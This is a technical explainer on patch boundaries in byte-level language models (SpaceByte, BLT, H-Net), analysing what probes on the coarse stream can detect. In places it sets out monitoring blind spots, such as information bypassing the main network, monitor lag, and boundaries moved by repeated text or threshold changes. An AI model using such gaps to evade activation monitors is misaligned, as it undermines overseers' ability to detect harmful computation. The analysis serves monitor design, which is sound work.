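# Entropy-based and learned patch boundaries in byte-level language models, and what a monitor of the coarse stream can see

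## Byte-level models with a coarse stream

A byte-level language model reads and writes text as raw bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store it. Most language models instead use tokens, which are fragments of words from a list fixed before training. Bytes preserve spelling exactly, but a text contains far more bytes than tokens. Several research groups handle the extra length by grouping consecutive bytes into patches. A large network then does most of the model's computation on one vector (a list of numbers) per patch. The sequence of these vectors is the coarse stream.

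A model can start a new patch at fixed intervals, at spaces, or wherever a trained component places the boundary. This design choice determines how much compute the model uses and which stretches of text share a vector. The grouping of text matters to anyone inspecting the model's internals, for instance by checking its vectors for signs of deception or of a harmful request. The coarse stream runs through the largest part of the network, so it seems like the obvious place to check.

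### Why not run a large network on every byte?

In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter, digit or space takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three. The sentence "My dog barked." is 14 bytes long. A tokenizer would split it into a few tokens and give the network an index number for each. Meta's Llama 3 models use a list of 128,000 tokens that average 4.4 bytes each, according to *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024). The index number does not show how a token is spelled, which makes spelling tasks harder. On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter-manipulation tasks, the paper's byte-level model scored 54.1 and a Llama 3 model of the same size, 8 billion parameters, scored 27.5.

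Working on bytes also takes more computation, because a byte sequence is about four times as long as the token sequence for the same text (Slagle 2024, *SpaceByte*). In a large transformer, the standard network behind language models, most of the computation happens in the feedforward layers, which run separately at every position. *MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues 2023) calculates that these layers take more than 98% of the arithmetic in a model built like GPT-3. Attention, which compares each position with earlier ones, takes 1.4%, even though its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. A network with m parameters needs roughly 2m operations per position, so four times as many positions take about four times the work, and a more efficient form of attention barely changes that.

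The way out starts from the observation that most bytes are easy to predict. Pagnoni and colleagues give the example of the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" The first letter of the answer is hard. Once "M" is there, "ozart" follows almost by itself, and a small network can supply it. So a model can run its large network once per patch and leave the bytes in between to small ones. With a large network of m₁ parameters, a small one of m₂ and patches of P bytes, Yu and colleagues estimate the cost per byte at

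2 × (m₁ / P + m₂) operations.

One configuration they analyse has m₁ = 170 billion, m₂ = 3.2 billion and P = 8. The formula gives about 49 billion operations per byte. Running all 173 billion parameters on every byte would take about 346 billion, seven times as many.

To compare models that cut text differently, researchers need a score that does not depend on the cutting. They use bits per byte. A model gives every possible next byte a probability, and the surprisal of the byte that actually came is minus the logarithm of its probability. Bits per byte is the average surprisal, in base 2:

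BPB = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the n bytes of the text.

A model that spread its probability evenly over all 256 byte values would score 8. One that always gave the right byte a probability of one half would score 1. For a token model, one adds up the surprisal over tokens and divides by the number of bytes. (This slightly overstates the token model's score, as Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, note, because the same string can arise from several token sequences and the usual calculation counts only one.)

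Slagle compared plain byte-level, token-based and patch-based models trained with the same amount of computation. On English books published before 1919, the plain byte-level transformer reached 1.138 bits per byte and the better of two token-based transformers reached 0.989. SpaceByte, his patch-based model, reached 1.009, closing most of the gap. On scientific papers and program code, it did slightly better than both token models.

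### One sentence through the network

Patch-based models all have three networks in the same order: a small encoder that runs on every byte, a large main network that runs once per patch, and a small decoder that runs on every byte. The names vary by paper, and "global model", "latent transformer" and "backbone" all mean the main network.

SpaceByte's patching rule is the easiest to follow by hand. Given the sentence "My dog barked.", the encoder turns the 14 bytes into 14 vectors. Each vector can contain information about its own byte and earlier ones, but not later ones, because the model's task is to predict what comes next. The patching rule then divides the sentence into three patches: "My" and "dog", each with the space after it, and "barked."

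Suppose the model has reached the space after "dog". That space closes a patch, so the main network takes a step. Its input is the encoder's vector at the space, which SpaceByte lengthens with zeros because the main network uses longer vectors than the encoder. The main network uses attention to connect this vector with those of all earlier patches in the context. SpaceByte then trims the result back to the shorter length and passes it to the decoder, which assigns a probability to each possible next byte, ideally a high one to "b".

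The main network does not run again to predict "a", "r", "k", "e", "d" or the full stop. The encoder and decoder handle these predictions, and the decoder can still use what the main network computed at the space. Predicting the whole sentence therefore takes three main-network steps: one at the marker that opens the text, one after "My" and one after "dog". The full stop triggers a fourth step, which helps predict the text that follows the sentence.

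Other models make the patch vector differently. MegaByte (Yu et al.) concatenates the vectors of all the bytes in the patch. The Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT (Pagnoni et al.), uses attention to pool them into one vector. H-Net (Hwang et al.) keeps the encoder's vector at the boundary and drops the others from the coarse stream. In BLT and H-Net, as in SpaceByte, the decoder also receives the encoder's output through a byte-level path that skips the main network.

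In the largest BLT model, the encoder has 20 million parameters, the decoder 120 million and the main network 6.4 billion, or 98% of the three together. This count leaves out the large tables of vectors for short byte sequences that feed the encoder, which Hwang and colleagues put at about 3 billion further parameters. Including them lowers the main network's share to roughly two thirds. The main network still does most of the computing, because the model only looks up stored values in the tables.

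### Four ways to place a boundary

The simplest method, strided patching, starts a new patch every k bytes regardless of the text. MegaByte and the earlier Hourglass Transformer both use it. Its drawback is that patches can split words. With k = 4, the example sentence becomes "My d", "og b", "arke" and "d.". Its advantage is that the boundaries are known before any of the text is read.

SpaceByte puts its boundaries where words begin. Slagle calls a byte space-like if it is not a letter, a digit or one of the continuation bytes that complete a multi-byte character, so punctuation counts as well as spaces. A new patch starts after every space-like byte that does not follow another space-like byte. Patches average about six bytes in books and scientific papers and about eight in code. The rule is fixed, but where the boundaries fall depends on the text.

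BLT sets patch boundaries with a small, separately trained language model that processes the bytes first. In this method, called entropy patching, a new patch starts where the entropy of the small model's next-byte prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. Unlike the space rule, entropy patching makes the average patch length adjustable. A higher threshold gives longer patches, so BLT needs less compute.

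The fourth method trains the boundary decision as part of the model. A component called a router scores every position and is trained together with everything else. In *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling*, Nawrot, Chorowski and colleagues (2022) added such a component to the Hourglass Transformer. They also tried training it to imitate a tokenizer or to mark spikes in entropy, and tried linguistically inspired boundaries. Hwang and colleagues report that the version that learned its boundaries freely was unstable in training and did worse than the versions that used spaces or entropy spikes. H-Net is their attempt to make free learning work, with a router that compares the encoder's vectors at neighbouring bytes.

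Hwang and colleagues separate fixed intervals from rules that depend on the text. *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026) instead makes its main distinction between models that learn their boundaries and all others, because in the others the boundary rule is separate from the training of the main model. Both distinctions matter for monitoring, because someone who writes the text can move boundaries only if they depend on the text, and training the model can move them only if they are learned.

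All of this research is still at modest scale. Pagnoni and colleagues trained BLT models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that they matched the performance of Llama 3 models trained with the same amount of computation. The main H-Net experiments used models of up to 1.6 billion parameters.

### Probes, monitors and the coarse stream

A monitor is a system that watches a model for signs of trouble. It can go over the text the model produces, or it can look inside, at the vectors the model computes on the way. The usual tool for looking inside is a probe, a small classifier that engineers train to recognise a property from a vector. They collect vectors from texts with the property and from texts without it, say requests for help with a crime and harmless requests, and fit a formula that separates the two. In the simplest case the formula is a weighted sum: multiply each number in the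 vector h by a weight, add a constant, and squash the result into a score between 0 and 1,

score = σ(w · h + b).

The monitor then computes this score for every new vector and flags any whose score passes a threshold. The probe adds little computation because the model has already produced h.

A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the vectors at that point in the network. Failure is harder to interpret, because the information may be absent or may be present in a form that a small classifier cannot detect. Operators also have to decide where in the network to attach the probe, since it receives only the vectors they give it.

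Operators who monitor a token-based transformer mainly have to choose a layer, since every token passes through every layer. In a patch-based model, they must also choose between the byte-level vectors in the encoder and decoder and the coarse stream that connects them.

Monitoring the coarse stream has two advantages. The first is that there are fewer vectors to check. At BLT's average patch size of 4.5 bytes, a text of 9,000 bytes gives about 2,000 coarse vectors, close to the number of tokens Llama 3 would use for it. The second is that these vectors pass through the main network, which does most of the computing. If a model computes whether a request is dangerous, or plans an answer several sentences ahead, that computation seems most likely to happen there. The encoder in the largest BLT model has only one layer, which leaves little room for elaborate reasoning before the main network.

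This is an inference from the layout, though, and the designers chose the layout for efficiency and robustness. Yu and colleagues wanted to model sequences of a million bytes. Pagnoni and colleagues report that BLT can cut computation at run time by up to half for a small loss in quality, and that it handles misspelled and garbled input better. On a deliberately corrupted version of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 64.3, against 56.9 for a Llama 3 model trained on the same amount of text. Training rewards these models for predicting the next byte well with a given amount of computation. It does not favor coarse vectors that also carry information useful to a monitor but unnecessary for the prediction.

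These models also differ from token models in that information can reach the output through the byte-level path without passing through the main network, and most bytes never get a main-network step of their own. This raises the first question, which is whether information can stay out of the coarse stream and, if so, whether that depends on the text, the training, or the model itself as it runs.

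The second question is whether fixed patches would, on balance, make the coarse stream more reliable to monitor. Under strided patching, neither the text nor the model can shift a boundary, so a monitor would always know which bytes each vector represents. But the same word may get a different vector depending on where it falls in the patch, so a probe that relies on recognising familiar patterns may work less well.

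## Entropy patching in the Byte Latent Transformer

BLT's patch boundaries depend on how uncertain a small language model, the entropy model, is about the next byte. At every position, the entropy model assigns a probability to each of the next byte's 256 possible values.

### Two rules for placing a boundary

The entropy at position i measures how widely the probability is spread:

H(xᵢ) = −Σ p(xᵢ = v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × log p(xᵢ = v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the 256 byte values v.

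Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so the minus sign makes the entropy zero or positive. Equation 1 in Pagnoni and colleagues' 2024 preprint omits the sign, but their 2025 ACL conference version includes it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Entropy ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to ln 256, or about 5.55 nats, when all byte values are equally likely.

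Suppose the entropy model gives four possible next bytes the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is

0.5 × 0.693 + 0.25 × 1.386 + 2 × (0.125 × 2.079) = 1.21 nats.

At another position, one byte has a probability of 0.97 and another has 0.03. The entropy there is

0.97 × 0.030 + 0.03 × 3.507 = 0.13 nats.

Under the global rule, a patch starts wherever the entropy H(xᵢ) exceeds a fixed threshold θ. Only the first of these two positions is a boundary when θ = 0.6, but both are when θ = 0.1.

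Entropy is the average surprisal over the entropy model's predicted distribution for the next byte, so it does not depend on which byte actually comes. If the byte with a probability of 0.03 appears, its surprisal is 3.5 nats, but it still does not start a patch at a threshold of 0.6. The byte after it may start one, if the unlikely byte raises the entropy of the next prediction above the threshold.

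Pagnoni and colleagues also tried a rule that looks at the change in entropy from one byte to the next. Under this rise rule, a patch starts where

H(xᵢ) − H(xᵢ₋₁) > θ.

Entropy usually falls within a word or name, as each letter narrows down the rest, so a clear rise suggests that something new is starting. If the two positions in the example are neighbours and the uncertain one comes first, the entropy drops from 1.21 to 0.13, and the second position is not a boundary at either threshold. In the opposite order, the entropy rises by 1.08, which is enough for a boundary at both thresholds.

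The paper illustrates the global rule with a sentence that ends in "a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin." The entropy exceeds the threshold at "G", because almost any name could follow "by". It exceeds the threshold again at "e", because many names begin with G, and then stays below it to the end of the name. "G" therefore becomes a one-byte patch, and the remaining 17 bytes, "eorge R.R. Martin", become a single patch. The coarse stream has one vector for each of these patches.

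### The entropy model

The standard entropy model is a transformer with about 100 million parameters, 14 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. In each layer, a byte can attend to at most the 512 bytes before it, although some information from further back can reach it through earlier layers.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained the entropy model separately, as an ordinary byte-level language model on the same kind of data as BLT. They then used it to preprocess the training text as it loads. The entropy model processes the bytes and the threshold rule marks the boundaries, so BLT's encoder, main network and decoder receive text already divided into patches.

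Training BLT can therefore change what the encoder puts into a patch vector, but not which bytes the patch covers, even if a different grouping would lower the loss.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Pagnoni and colleagues explain that they kept the entropy model separate from BLT so that a second training objective would not compete with byte prediction. In early experiments, they used BLT's own encoder as the entropy model and saw signs of a trade-off, which they suspected would get worse in larger models. They leave jointly trained boundaries to future work.

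Entropy patching can also use a predictor inside the main model. One of the models in *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) adds two transformer layers on top of the encoder, followed by a component that predicts the next byte, and starts a patch where the entropy of that prediction exceeds a threshold. The extra layers work on the encoder's vectors, so any training that changes the encoder can also shift the boundaries. BLT's entropy comes from outside the main model, so training that model cannot shift the boundaries in this way.

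In Meta's released model code, the caller can supply the patch boundaries as a list of patch lengths along with the bytes. If the caller supplies no list, a built-in patching component computes one. An auditor who has the text, the entropy model and the threshold could work out which bytes each coarse vector covers without running BLT itself. The auditor could also supply a different list, such as one with a boundary every four bytes, though a model trained on entropy patches might perform poorly with it.

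The entropy model adds some computation because it has to run on every byte. The paper's formula for BLT's computation includes the encoder, the main network, the decoder and the attention layers that connect them, but leaves out the entropy model. At two operations per parameter, the entropy model's 100 million parameters take about 0.2 billion operations per byte. The largest BLT model's main network, with 6.4 billion parameters and 4.5 bytes per patch, takes about 2.8 billion, so the omission hardly matters there. But with a main network of 1 billion parameters and the same patch length, the entropy model would need nearly half as much computation as the main network.

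To test how the entropy model affects BLT's performance, Pagnoni and colleagues trained entropy models with 1 million to 100 million parameters and context windows of 64 to 512 bytes. They used these to place patch boundaries for BLT models of 400 million and 1 billion parameters, then compared the BLT models' bits per byte. Larger entropy models and longer windows both helped, with diminishing returns beyond 50 million parameters at a window of 512 bytes. The plotted results cover only six combinations of size and window, and the experiment does not show whether a window longer than 512 bytes would help further.

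At the other extreme, if the entropy model uses only the last few bytes, a lookup table can replace it. A table for the last two bytes would need 256 × 256 = 65,536 entries. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *When the next byte's type is fixed*, notes that BLT's code contains an unused patching component of this kind. With such a table, text more than two bytes back could not move a boundary, so boundaries would be much easier to predict by hand. But the ablation suggests that BLT's own predictions would be worse.

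### Why a boundary may not depend on later bytes

A model that is generating text has to decide whether to run the main network before it produces the next byte. It cannot wait to see how the text continues. Pagnoni and colleagues call a patching method incremental if it meets this condition. Let f be the function that marks each byte of a text with 1 if it starts a patch and 0 if it does not. The method is incremental if, for every position i,

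f(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = the first i − 1 marks of f(x₁, …, xₙ).

Patching the beginning of a text on its own gives the same boundaries there as patching the whole text.

The usual tokenizers fail this test because a later letter can change an earlier boundary. Suppose a tokenizer's list contains "int", "e", "er" and "inter". It splits the string "inte" into "int" and "e", but if the next letter is "r", it can join everything into the single token "inter", which removes the boundary before the "e". This isn't a problem for a token model, which generates whole tokens, but BLT generates one byte at a time, so it needs boundaries that later bytes cannot change.

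Entropy patching meets the condition under both rules because the entropy at position i depends only on the bytes before i. Changing the byte at i can therefore move later boundaries but not the boundary just before it. During generation, the bytes that determine a boundary include ones that BLT itself has produced.

The comments in Meta's code show that the end of a patch triggers a main-network step, as in SpaceByte. In the example with the author's name, the high entropy at "e" closes the patch "G", and all 17 bytes of "eorge R.R. Martin" use the same main-network output. This patch closes, and its own vector enters the main network, only when the entropy exceeds the threshold again.

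The main network thus runs just before a hard byte, using the patches that are already complete. The hard byte reaches the coarse stream later, together with the easier bytes that follow it. A monitor on the coarse stream therefore lags behind the output by an amount that depends on how predictable the text is. While BLT is writing the 17-byte patch, the coarse stream has no vector for any of those bytes. The code makes the first patch exactly one byte long so that the main network can help predict the second byte.

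### How the encoder builds a patch vector

Patches vary in length, but the main network needs a vector of the same size for each. BLT's encoder first gives every byte a vector that also contains information about the short byte sequences ending at that byte. A transformer layer then lets each byte attend to up to 512 earlier bytes in the same document. This attention can cross patch boundaries, so a byte's vector can already contain some context from earlier patches.

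Next, BLT's encoder max-pools the byte vectors of the patch, taking the largest value in each coordinate. For a patch of three bytes with the vectors (2, 0), (1, 3) and (0, 1), the pooled vector is (2, 3). The encoder then applies a learned linear map to the pooled vector to get the initial patch vector.

The encoder then refines this vector by cross-attention, a form of attention in which one set of vectors draws information from another. Here the patch vector draws on the byte vectors:

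new P = P + Wₒ × (softmax(QKᵀ / √d) × V).

Q is a query computed from the patch vector P. K and V are keys and values computed from the byte vectors, and d is the length of a key. Each entry of QKᵀ measures how well a byte matches the query, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A learned linear map, Wₒ, is applied to the weighted average of the values, and the result updates the patch vector.

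To continue the example without the learned maps, suppose the three bytes get the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted average of their vectors is

0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 3) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1.6, 0.7).

Adding this to the pooled vector gives (3.6, 3.7). The actual model learns its linear maps in training and uses several sets of weights in parallel.

A mask lets each patch vector draw directly on any byte in its own patch, but not on bytes in other patches. The main network uses longer vectors than the encoder, so the encoder produces several pieces per patch and joins them. In the 1-billion-parameter BLT model, the encoder uses 1,024 numbers per byte and the main network uses 2,048 per patch, so each patch vector is made from two pieces.

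Pagnoni and colleagues tested how much cross-attention contributes in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion bytes. Without cross-attention, the model scored 0.866 bits per byte on a sample of the training data. With cross-attention only in the encoder, and without pooling to set the starting query, the score was worse, between 0.886 and 0.891. The best models, which also used cross-attention in the decoder and started from a pooled query, reached 0.844 to 0.846. Most of the gain came from the decoder. When the encoder's cross-attention is switched off, Meta's code uses pooling alone to reduce each variable-length patch to one vector.

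In either case, every byte of a patch can affect the patch vector, which makes it a more promising place for a probe than a vector taken from a single byte. But all patch vectors are the same size, whether they represent the one-byte patch "G" or the 17-byte patch after it, and nothing in the design ensures that a particular detail of the longer patch survives the pooling and averaging. The encoder learns to keep what helps to predict bytes, and the decoder has its own access to the byte vectors.

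### Entropy drift on repetitive text

Just after processing a phrase, a language model usually predicts a repetition of it with confidence. The entropy at most of the repeated bytes is then below the threshold, so entropy patching places few or no boundaries inside the repetition and the patches grow. Pagnoni and colleagues call this entropy drift.

Entropy patching can produce very large patches when text repeats. Pagnoni and colleagues noticed this in multiple-choice questions, where the answer options often share most of their wording. In a question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the phrase "10 times, with an rms deviation of about" occurs four times. The entropy model divides the first occurrence into many patches. The next three fall within very large patches, so the main network takes far fewer steps than a token model would over the same text. Pagnoni and colleagues point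 out that this saves computation but may be undesirable for reasoning.

Drift also makes patching inconsistent, as strided patching is, since the same phrase can span many patches early in a text and be only part of one patch later. A probe trained on coarse vectors from first occurrences would then have to detect the phrase in a vector that also covers the surrounding text. Anyone who writes the text can cause this by repeating a passage.

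Pagnoni and colleagues made two changes for their largest entropy-patched model. The first was to reset the entropy model's context at every new line. If each answer option is on its own line, the entropy model processes it without the earlier options, so wording the options share no longer counts as repetition. BLT itself still has the full text. The reset does not help with repetition within a line, and it probably adds some boundaries at the start of each line, where the entropy model has little context.

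Second, they used the rise rule, which they found less sensitive to drift. This makes sense if repetition lowers the entropy by a similar amount at neighbouring bytes. Suppose the entropy rises from 0.7 to 1.5 at the start of a word, and after some repetition it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 instead. A global threshold of 1.0 would miss the second case, but a rise threshold of 0.6 catches both because the rise is 0.8 each time. If repetition pushes all the entropies close to zero, though, there is no rise to detect, and the reset is needed.

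The 2025 version of the paper compares 8-billion-parameter models trained with the same amount of computation. The scores are percentages, and the average covers seven benchmarks. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Bytes per token or patch | MMLU | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (tokens) | 4.4 | 58.1 | 31.1 | 60.0 |
| BLT, boundaries at spaces | 6.1 | 54.8 | 27.4 | 58.0 |
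| BLT, global rule | 4.5 | 56.2 | 29.3 | 59.7 |
| BLT, rise rule | 4.5 | 57.4 | 35.4 | 61.1 |

Pagnoni and colleagues link the global rule's lower score on structured tasks such as MMLU to drift. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the two rules differ by only 1.2 points on MMLU, and HumanEval accounts for more than half of the difference in the average. The resets were introduced together with the rise rule, so they may also have contributed. In the scaling experiments, the two rules gave equivalent bits per byte. Changing the boundary rule can therefore change which bytes share a vector without changing the average quality of the predictions.

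### Choosing the threshold, and changing it later

Pagnoni and colleagues choose an average patch length, such as 4.5, 6 or 8 bytes, and then find the threshold that produces it on the training data. To keep comparisons fair, they give models with longer patches fewer patches per sequence, so the average context stays at about 8,000 bytes on one dataset and 16,000 on the other.

Individual patches can be much longer than the average. During training, the software truncates byte sequences at 12,000 or 24,000 bytes, depending on the dataset, because unusually large patches could otherwise exhaust memory. The documentation of the released 1-billion-parameter model, Hugging Face's *Byte Latent Transformer (BLT)* (2025), lists a setting for maximum patch length, but it imposes no limit by default. A monitor that relies on the average length could therefore receive a single vector that represents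 a long stretch of predictable text.

The threshold can also change after training. Pagnoni and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with a threshold of 0.6 and lowered it to 0.1 for the evaluations, which improved the benchmark results but required more steps of the main network. In the 2024 preprint, this model used the rise rule, so both thresholds apply to the increase in entropy from one byte to the next. The effect is less drastic than under the global rule, where every position with an entropy above 0.1 would start a patch, but the patches must still have been shorter than at the training threshold. The 4.5-byte average in the table refers to the training data, so the main network ran more often during the evaluations than that average suggests.

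Hugging Face lists a default threshold of 1.335 for the 1-billion-parameter model. This threshold applies to the entropy itself, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.6 and 0.1. If it is in nats, neither position in the worked example would start a patch. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with written solutions, Vera Zúñiga found that the default starts a patch at 25.5% of the solution bytes, or one in about 3.9. Reducing this to 10% required a threshold of about 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats. At that level, the patches are longer than those the model was trained on, and the rule skips most of the numbers that result from a calculation.

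The threshold is therefore part of what needs checking when BLT is monitored. An operator can change it without retraining BLT, but the change alters which bytes go into each vector, even if BLT's weights, the probe and the text all stay the same. The operator would then need to retest a probe fitted at the old threshold, and probably refit it.

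## Learned boundaries in H-Net

H-Net trains the router that places boundaries jointly with the rest of the model. A change in the encoder can therefore move boundaries, which changes the vectors that reach the main network.

The router is hard to train because a boundary is either present or absent. Language models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss and then adjusts the weights to lower it. A tiny change in the router's weights usually moves no boundary, so the loss stays the same. Much of H-Net's machinery exists to give the router a usable gradient.

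### The router

The encoder produces a vector x̂ₜ for the byte at position t. The router multiplies this vector by two learned matrices to get a query qₜ and a key kₜ, then compares each query with the key of the byte before. It uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of two vectors. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The boundary score is

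pₜ = ½ × (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁)).

A patch starts at position t if the score pₜ is at least 0.5, which corresponds to a similarity of zero or less. For example, a similarity of 0.8 gives a score of 0.1 and no boundary, while −0.6 gives 0.8 and a boundary. H-Net sets the score of the first byte to 1, so every text begins with a boundary.

Hwang and colleagues chose this form because they expected neighbouring vectors to differ more where the context changes, for instance between words or phrases. But training can set the router's two matrices so that they map nearly identical encoder vectors to a query and a key that point in opposite directions. An auditor who compared only the raw encoder vectors could therefore get the boundaries wrong, and would also need the router's matrices.

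With fixed weights, the router gives the same text the same boundaries each time. Its score looks like a probability, but the router does not sample from it.

H-Net's router never uses later bytes, so boundaries don't change as the text grows, just as in entropy patching. Unlike BLT, H-Net also uses the byte at the boundary. The encoder has already processed that byte when the router scores it, so an unexpected byte can start a patch at its own position.

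Text from much further back can also affect the score. The standard H-Net encoder has four Mamba-2 layers, which process a sequence in order and carry forward a fixed-size running summary. Unlike BLT's entropy model, these layers have no 512-byte attention window, so an early passage can influence a boundary as long as the summary retains some trace of it.

### The kept vector sits at the start of its patch

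Only the encoder's vectors at boundaries enter H-Net's coarse stream. If the router places boundaries in "My dog barked." at the "M" and the two spaces, the patches are "My", " dog" and " barked.", and the coarse stream gets the vectors from bytes 1, 3 and 7.

Because the encoder works from left to right, the vector at byte 3 can contain information about "My" and the space, but not about the letters of "dog", which come later. It may contain a prediction of the next word. The word "dog" itself can first enter the coarse stream at byte 7, in the vector for the patch " barked." If the text stops at the full stop, none of the three vectors contains "barked".

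In general, H-Net's patch vector can summarise what came before the patch, plus the patch's first byte, whereas BLT's draws on every byte of its patch. Anyone training a probe on H-Net has to allow for this shift, because labelling each coarse vector with the text of its own patch would train the probe to find words that the encoder had not yet processed.

Hwang and colleagues describe the vectors in the same way. In their example "new product!", they take the vector at the space to stand for "new" and the vector at the exclamation mark to stand for the end of "product". The example illustrates what they expect the vectors to contain, but they did not test this with probes.

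They also built this shift into an experiment that converted Llama 3.2 3B, a token model, into an H-Net. They froze the model's main layers and trained a new encoder, router and decoder around them. The frozen layers take one vector per token, so the new encoder had to learn to produce similar vectors. At the first byte of a token, the training target was the previous token's vector, because the encoder had not yet received the rest of the new token.

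H-Net keeps only the boundary vector from each patch. Hwang and colleagues found that performance stayed about the same when they replaced this selection with max pooling, mean pooling or cross-attention within each patch. They conclude that the encoder learns by itself to gather the necessary context into the boundary vectors. That context is what the model needs to predict bytes, so the result doesn't show that details useful to a monitor also survive.

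The type of encoder matters more. In a comparison of four encoder and decoder designs, the one made only of transformer layers had the worst bits per byte, even though it used more computation and produced more patches. Results improved steadily as Mamba-2 layers replaced transformer layers. To test whether this was only because Mamba-2 handles raw bytes better, the researchers repeated the comparison with ordinary tokens as input, and Mamba-2 layers still helped. They take this as evidence that the advantage comes from compression. A transformer layer can look back at every stored position, while a Mamba-2 layer has to compress the past into a summary, as a boundary vector must also do.

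In the one-stage English models, the encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers and the main network's have 1,536 or 2,048. H-Net makes up the difference by appending the same learned numbers to every kept vector, whatever the text. A probe at the main network's input can therefore get information about the text only from the first 1,024 numbers.

### Smoothing uncertain patches

The main network produces one output vector per patch. Before the decoder receives these outputs, H-Net blends each one with the outputs before it:

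z̄ⱼ = Pⱼ × zⱼ + (1 − Pⱼ) × z̄ⱼ₋₁.

Here zⱼ is the main network's output for patch j, Pⱼ is the router's score at the boundary where the patch starts, and z̄ⱼ is the smoothed result. If the three boundaries in the example have scores of 1, 0.9 and 0.6, the smoothed output for " barked." is

0.6 × z₃ + 0.4 × (0.9 × z₂ + 0.1 × z₁) = 0.6 × z₃ + 0.36 × z₂ + 0.04 × z₁.

A boundary needs a score of at least 0.5, so the newest patch always contributes at least half of the blend, and almost all of it when the score is near 1.

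H-Net then copies the smoothed vector to every byte of the patch, adds the encoder's output through the byte-level path, and passes the sum to the decoder. Because the copying starts at the boundary byte, the output for " barked." helps predict the "b" and everything after it. The decoder predicts the space that opens the patch using the output for " dog".

Smoothing makes a bad boundary less harmful. Suppose the router starts a patch in the middle of "product" with a score of 0.5. With smoothing, half of the decoder's input still comes from earlier patches, whereas without it the decoder would get only the output for this fragment.

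H-Net's smoothing step blends the coarse vectors after the main network, so a probe inside the main network receives the vector for one patch position at a time. A probe placed after smoothing would receive a mixture of these vectors, in proportions that vary with the router's confidence.

To generate text, H-Net runs the encoder and router on each new byte. If the router finds a boundary, the main network takes a step and the smoothed output changes. Otherwise, the decoder continues with the previous output. Goomba Lab's *H-Nets*, a post on the blog of Gu's research group, compares this to speculative decoding, which speeds up ordinary language models. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large model checks them together and accepts as many as it can. Both methods run a small network at every position and a large one every few positions. The post also hypothesizes that H-Net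 makes speculative decoding unnecessary.

The large model in speculative decoding processes every proposed token and can reject it, but H-Net's main network has no such check. This difference matters for a monitor because the decoder's bytes become part of the text immediately, and the main network receives them later, only to the extent that the encoder has kept them in a boundary vector.

### How the router learns

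Smoothing also solves part of the gradient problem. A small change in a boundary score rarely moves the boundary, but it does change the blend. The derivative of the smoothed output with respect to the score is

∂z̄ⱼ / ∂Pⱼ = zⱼ − z̄ⱼ₋₁,

the difference between the new output and the old blend. If moving towards the new output would improve the prediction of the next bytes, training raises the score. If the old blend was more useful, training lowers the score, and after enough updates it may fall below 0.5, at which point the boundary disappears.

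This works only at existing boundaries. At any other byte the main network has not run, so there is no new output to compare with the old one. To reach these positions too, H-Net defines a confidence for every byte: cₜ = pₜ if the byte starts a patch, and cₜ = 1 − pₜ if it does not. It multiplies the vector copied to that byte by

cₜ + stopgradient(1 − cₜ).

This is a straight-through estimator, a standard trick for training yes-or-no decisions. The stopgradient instruction makes the software treat the second term as a constant when it computes gradients. Take a byte with a score of 0.1 and no boundary. Its confidence is 0.9, so the factor is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and the copied vector passes through unchanged. In the gradient calculation, however, the factor still varies with the confidence. If scaling up the copied vector at this byte would reduce the loss, training makes the router more confident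 that no boundary belongs there, whereas if scaling it down would reduce the loss, training raises the score towards a boundary.

The signal is indirect because training never reruns the main network with an extra boundary at that byte to check whether the prediction improves. Boundaries can also move for reasons unrelated to either signal. The router computes similarities from the encoder's vectors, so any update that makes these vectors more useful to the main network or the decoder can also change the similarities.

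Hwang and colleagues removed or replaced three parts of the mechanism, one at a time, in a two-stage model trained on 36 billion tokens of text. Without smoothing, the share of positions kept as boundaries fluctuated severely throughout training, and bits per byte got substantially worse. Training was also less stable and the final model worse when they replaced the cosine comparison with a component that predicts each boundary from a single vector, or when they left out the straight-through estimator, but neither change did as much damage as removing the smoothing.

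The instability matters for probes as well as for prediction. While the boundaries are shifting, the same text produces different coarse vectors at different stages of training, so a probe fitted to one checkpoint may not work on the next. Smoothing reduces the fluctuations, but further training can still move the boundaries unless the developers freeze both the router and the encoder.

### The ratio loss

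The main network could take a step at every byte, which would defeat the purpose of patching, or it could take hardly any. To steer between these extremes, Hwang and colleagues add a second term to the next-byte loss. For a target of one boundary per N bytes, the ratio loss is

L = N / (N − 1) × ((N − 1) × F × G + (1 − F) × (1 − G)).

F is the share of bytes that start a patch, and G is the average boundary score over all bytes. The formula is easier to understand after some rearranging:

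L = 1 + N² / (N − 1) × (F − 1/N) × (G − 1/N).

The loss equals 1 if either quantity is exactly on target. When the router makes confident decisions, with scores close to 0 or 1, F and G are nearly equal. For N = 6 the formula then becomes

L = 1 + 7.2 × (F − 1/6)².

The total training loss includes the ratio loss with a weight of 0.03. The last column below gives the weighted penalty when F and G are equal, calculated as 0.03 × (ratio loss − 1).

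| Average patch length | Share of bytes kept | Ratio loss | Weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte (every position kept) | 1 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 3 bytes | 0.333 | 1.2 | 0.006 |
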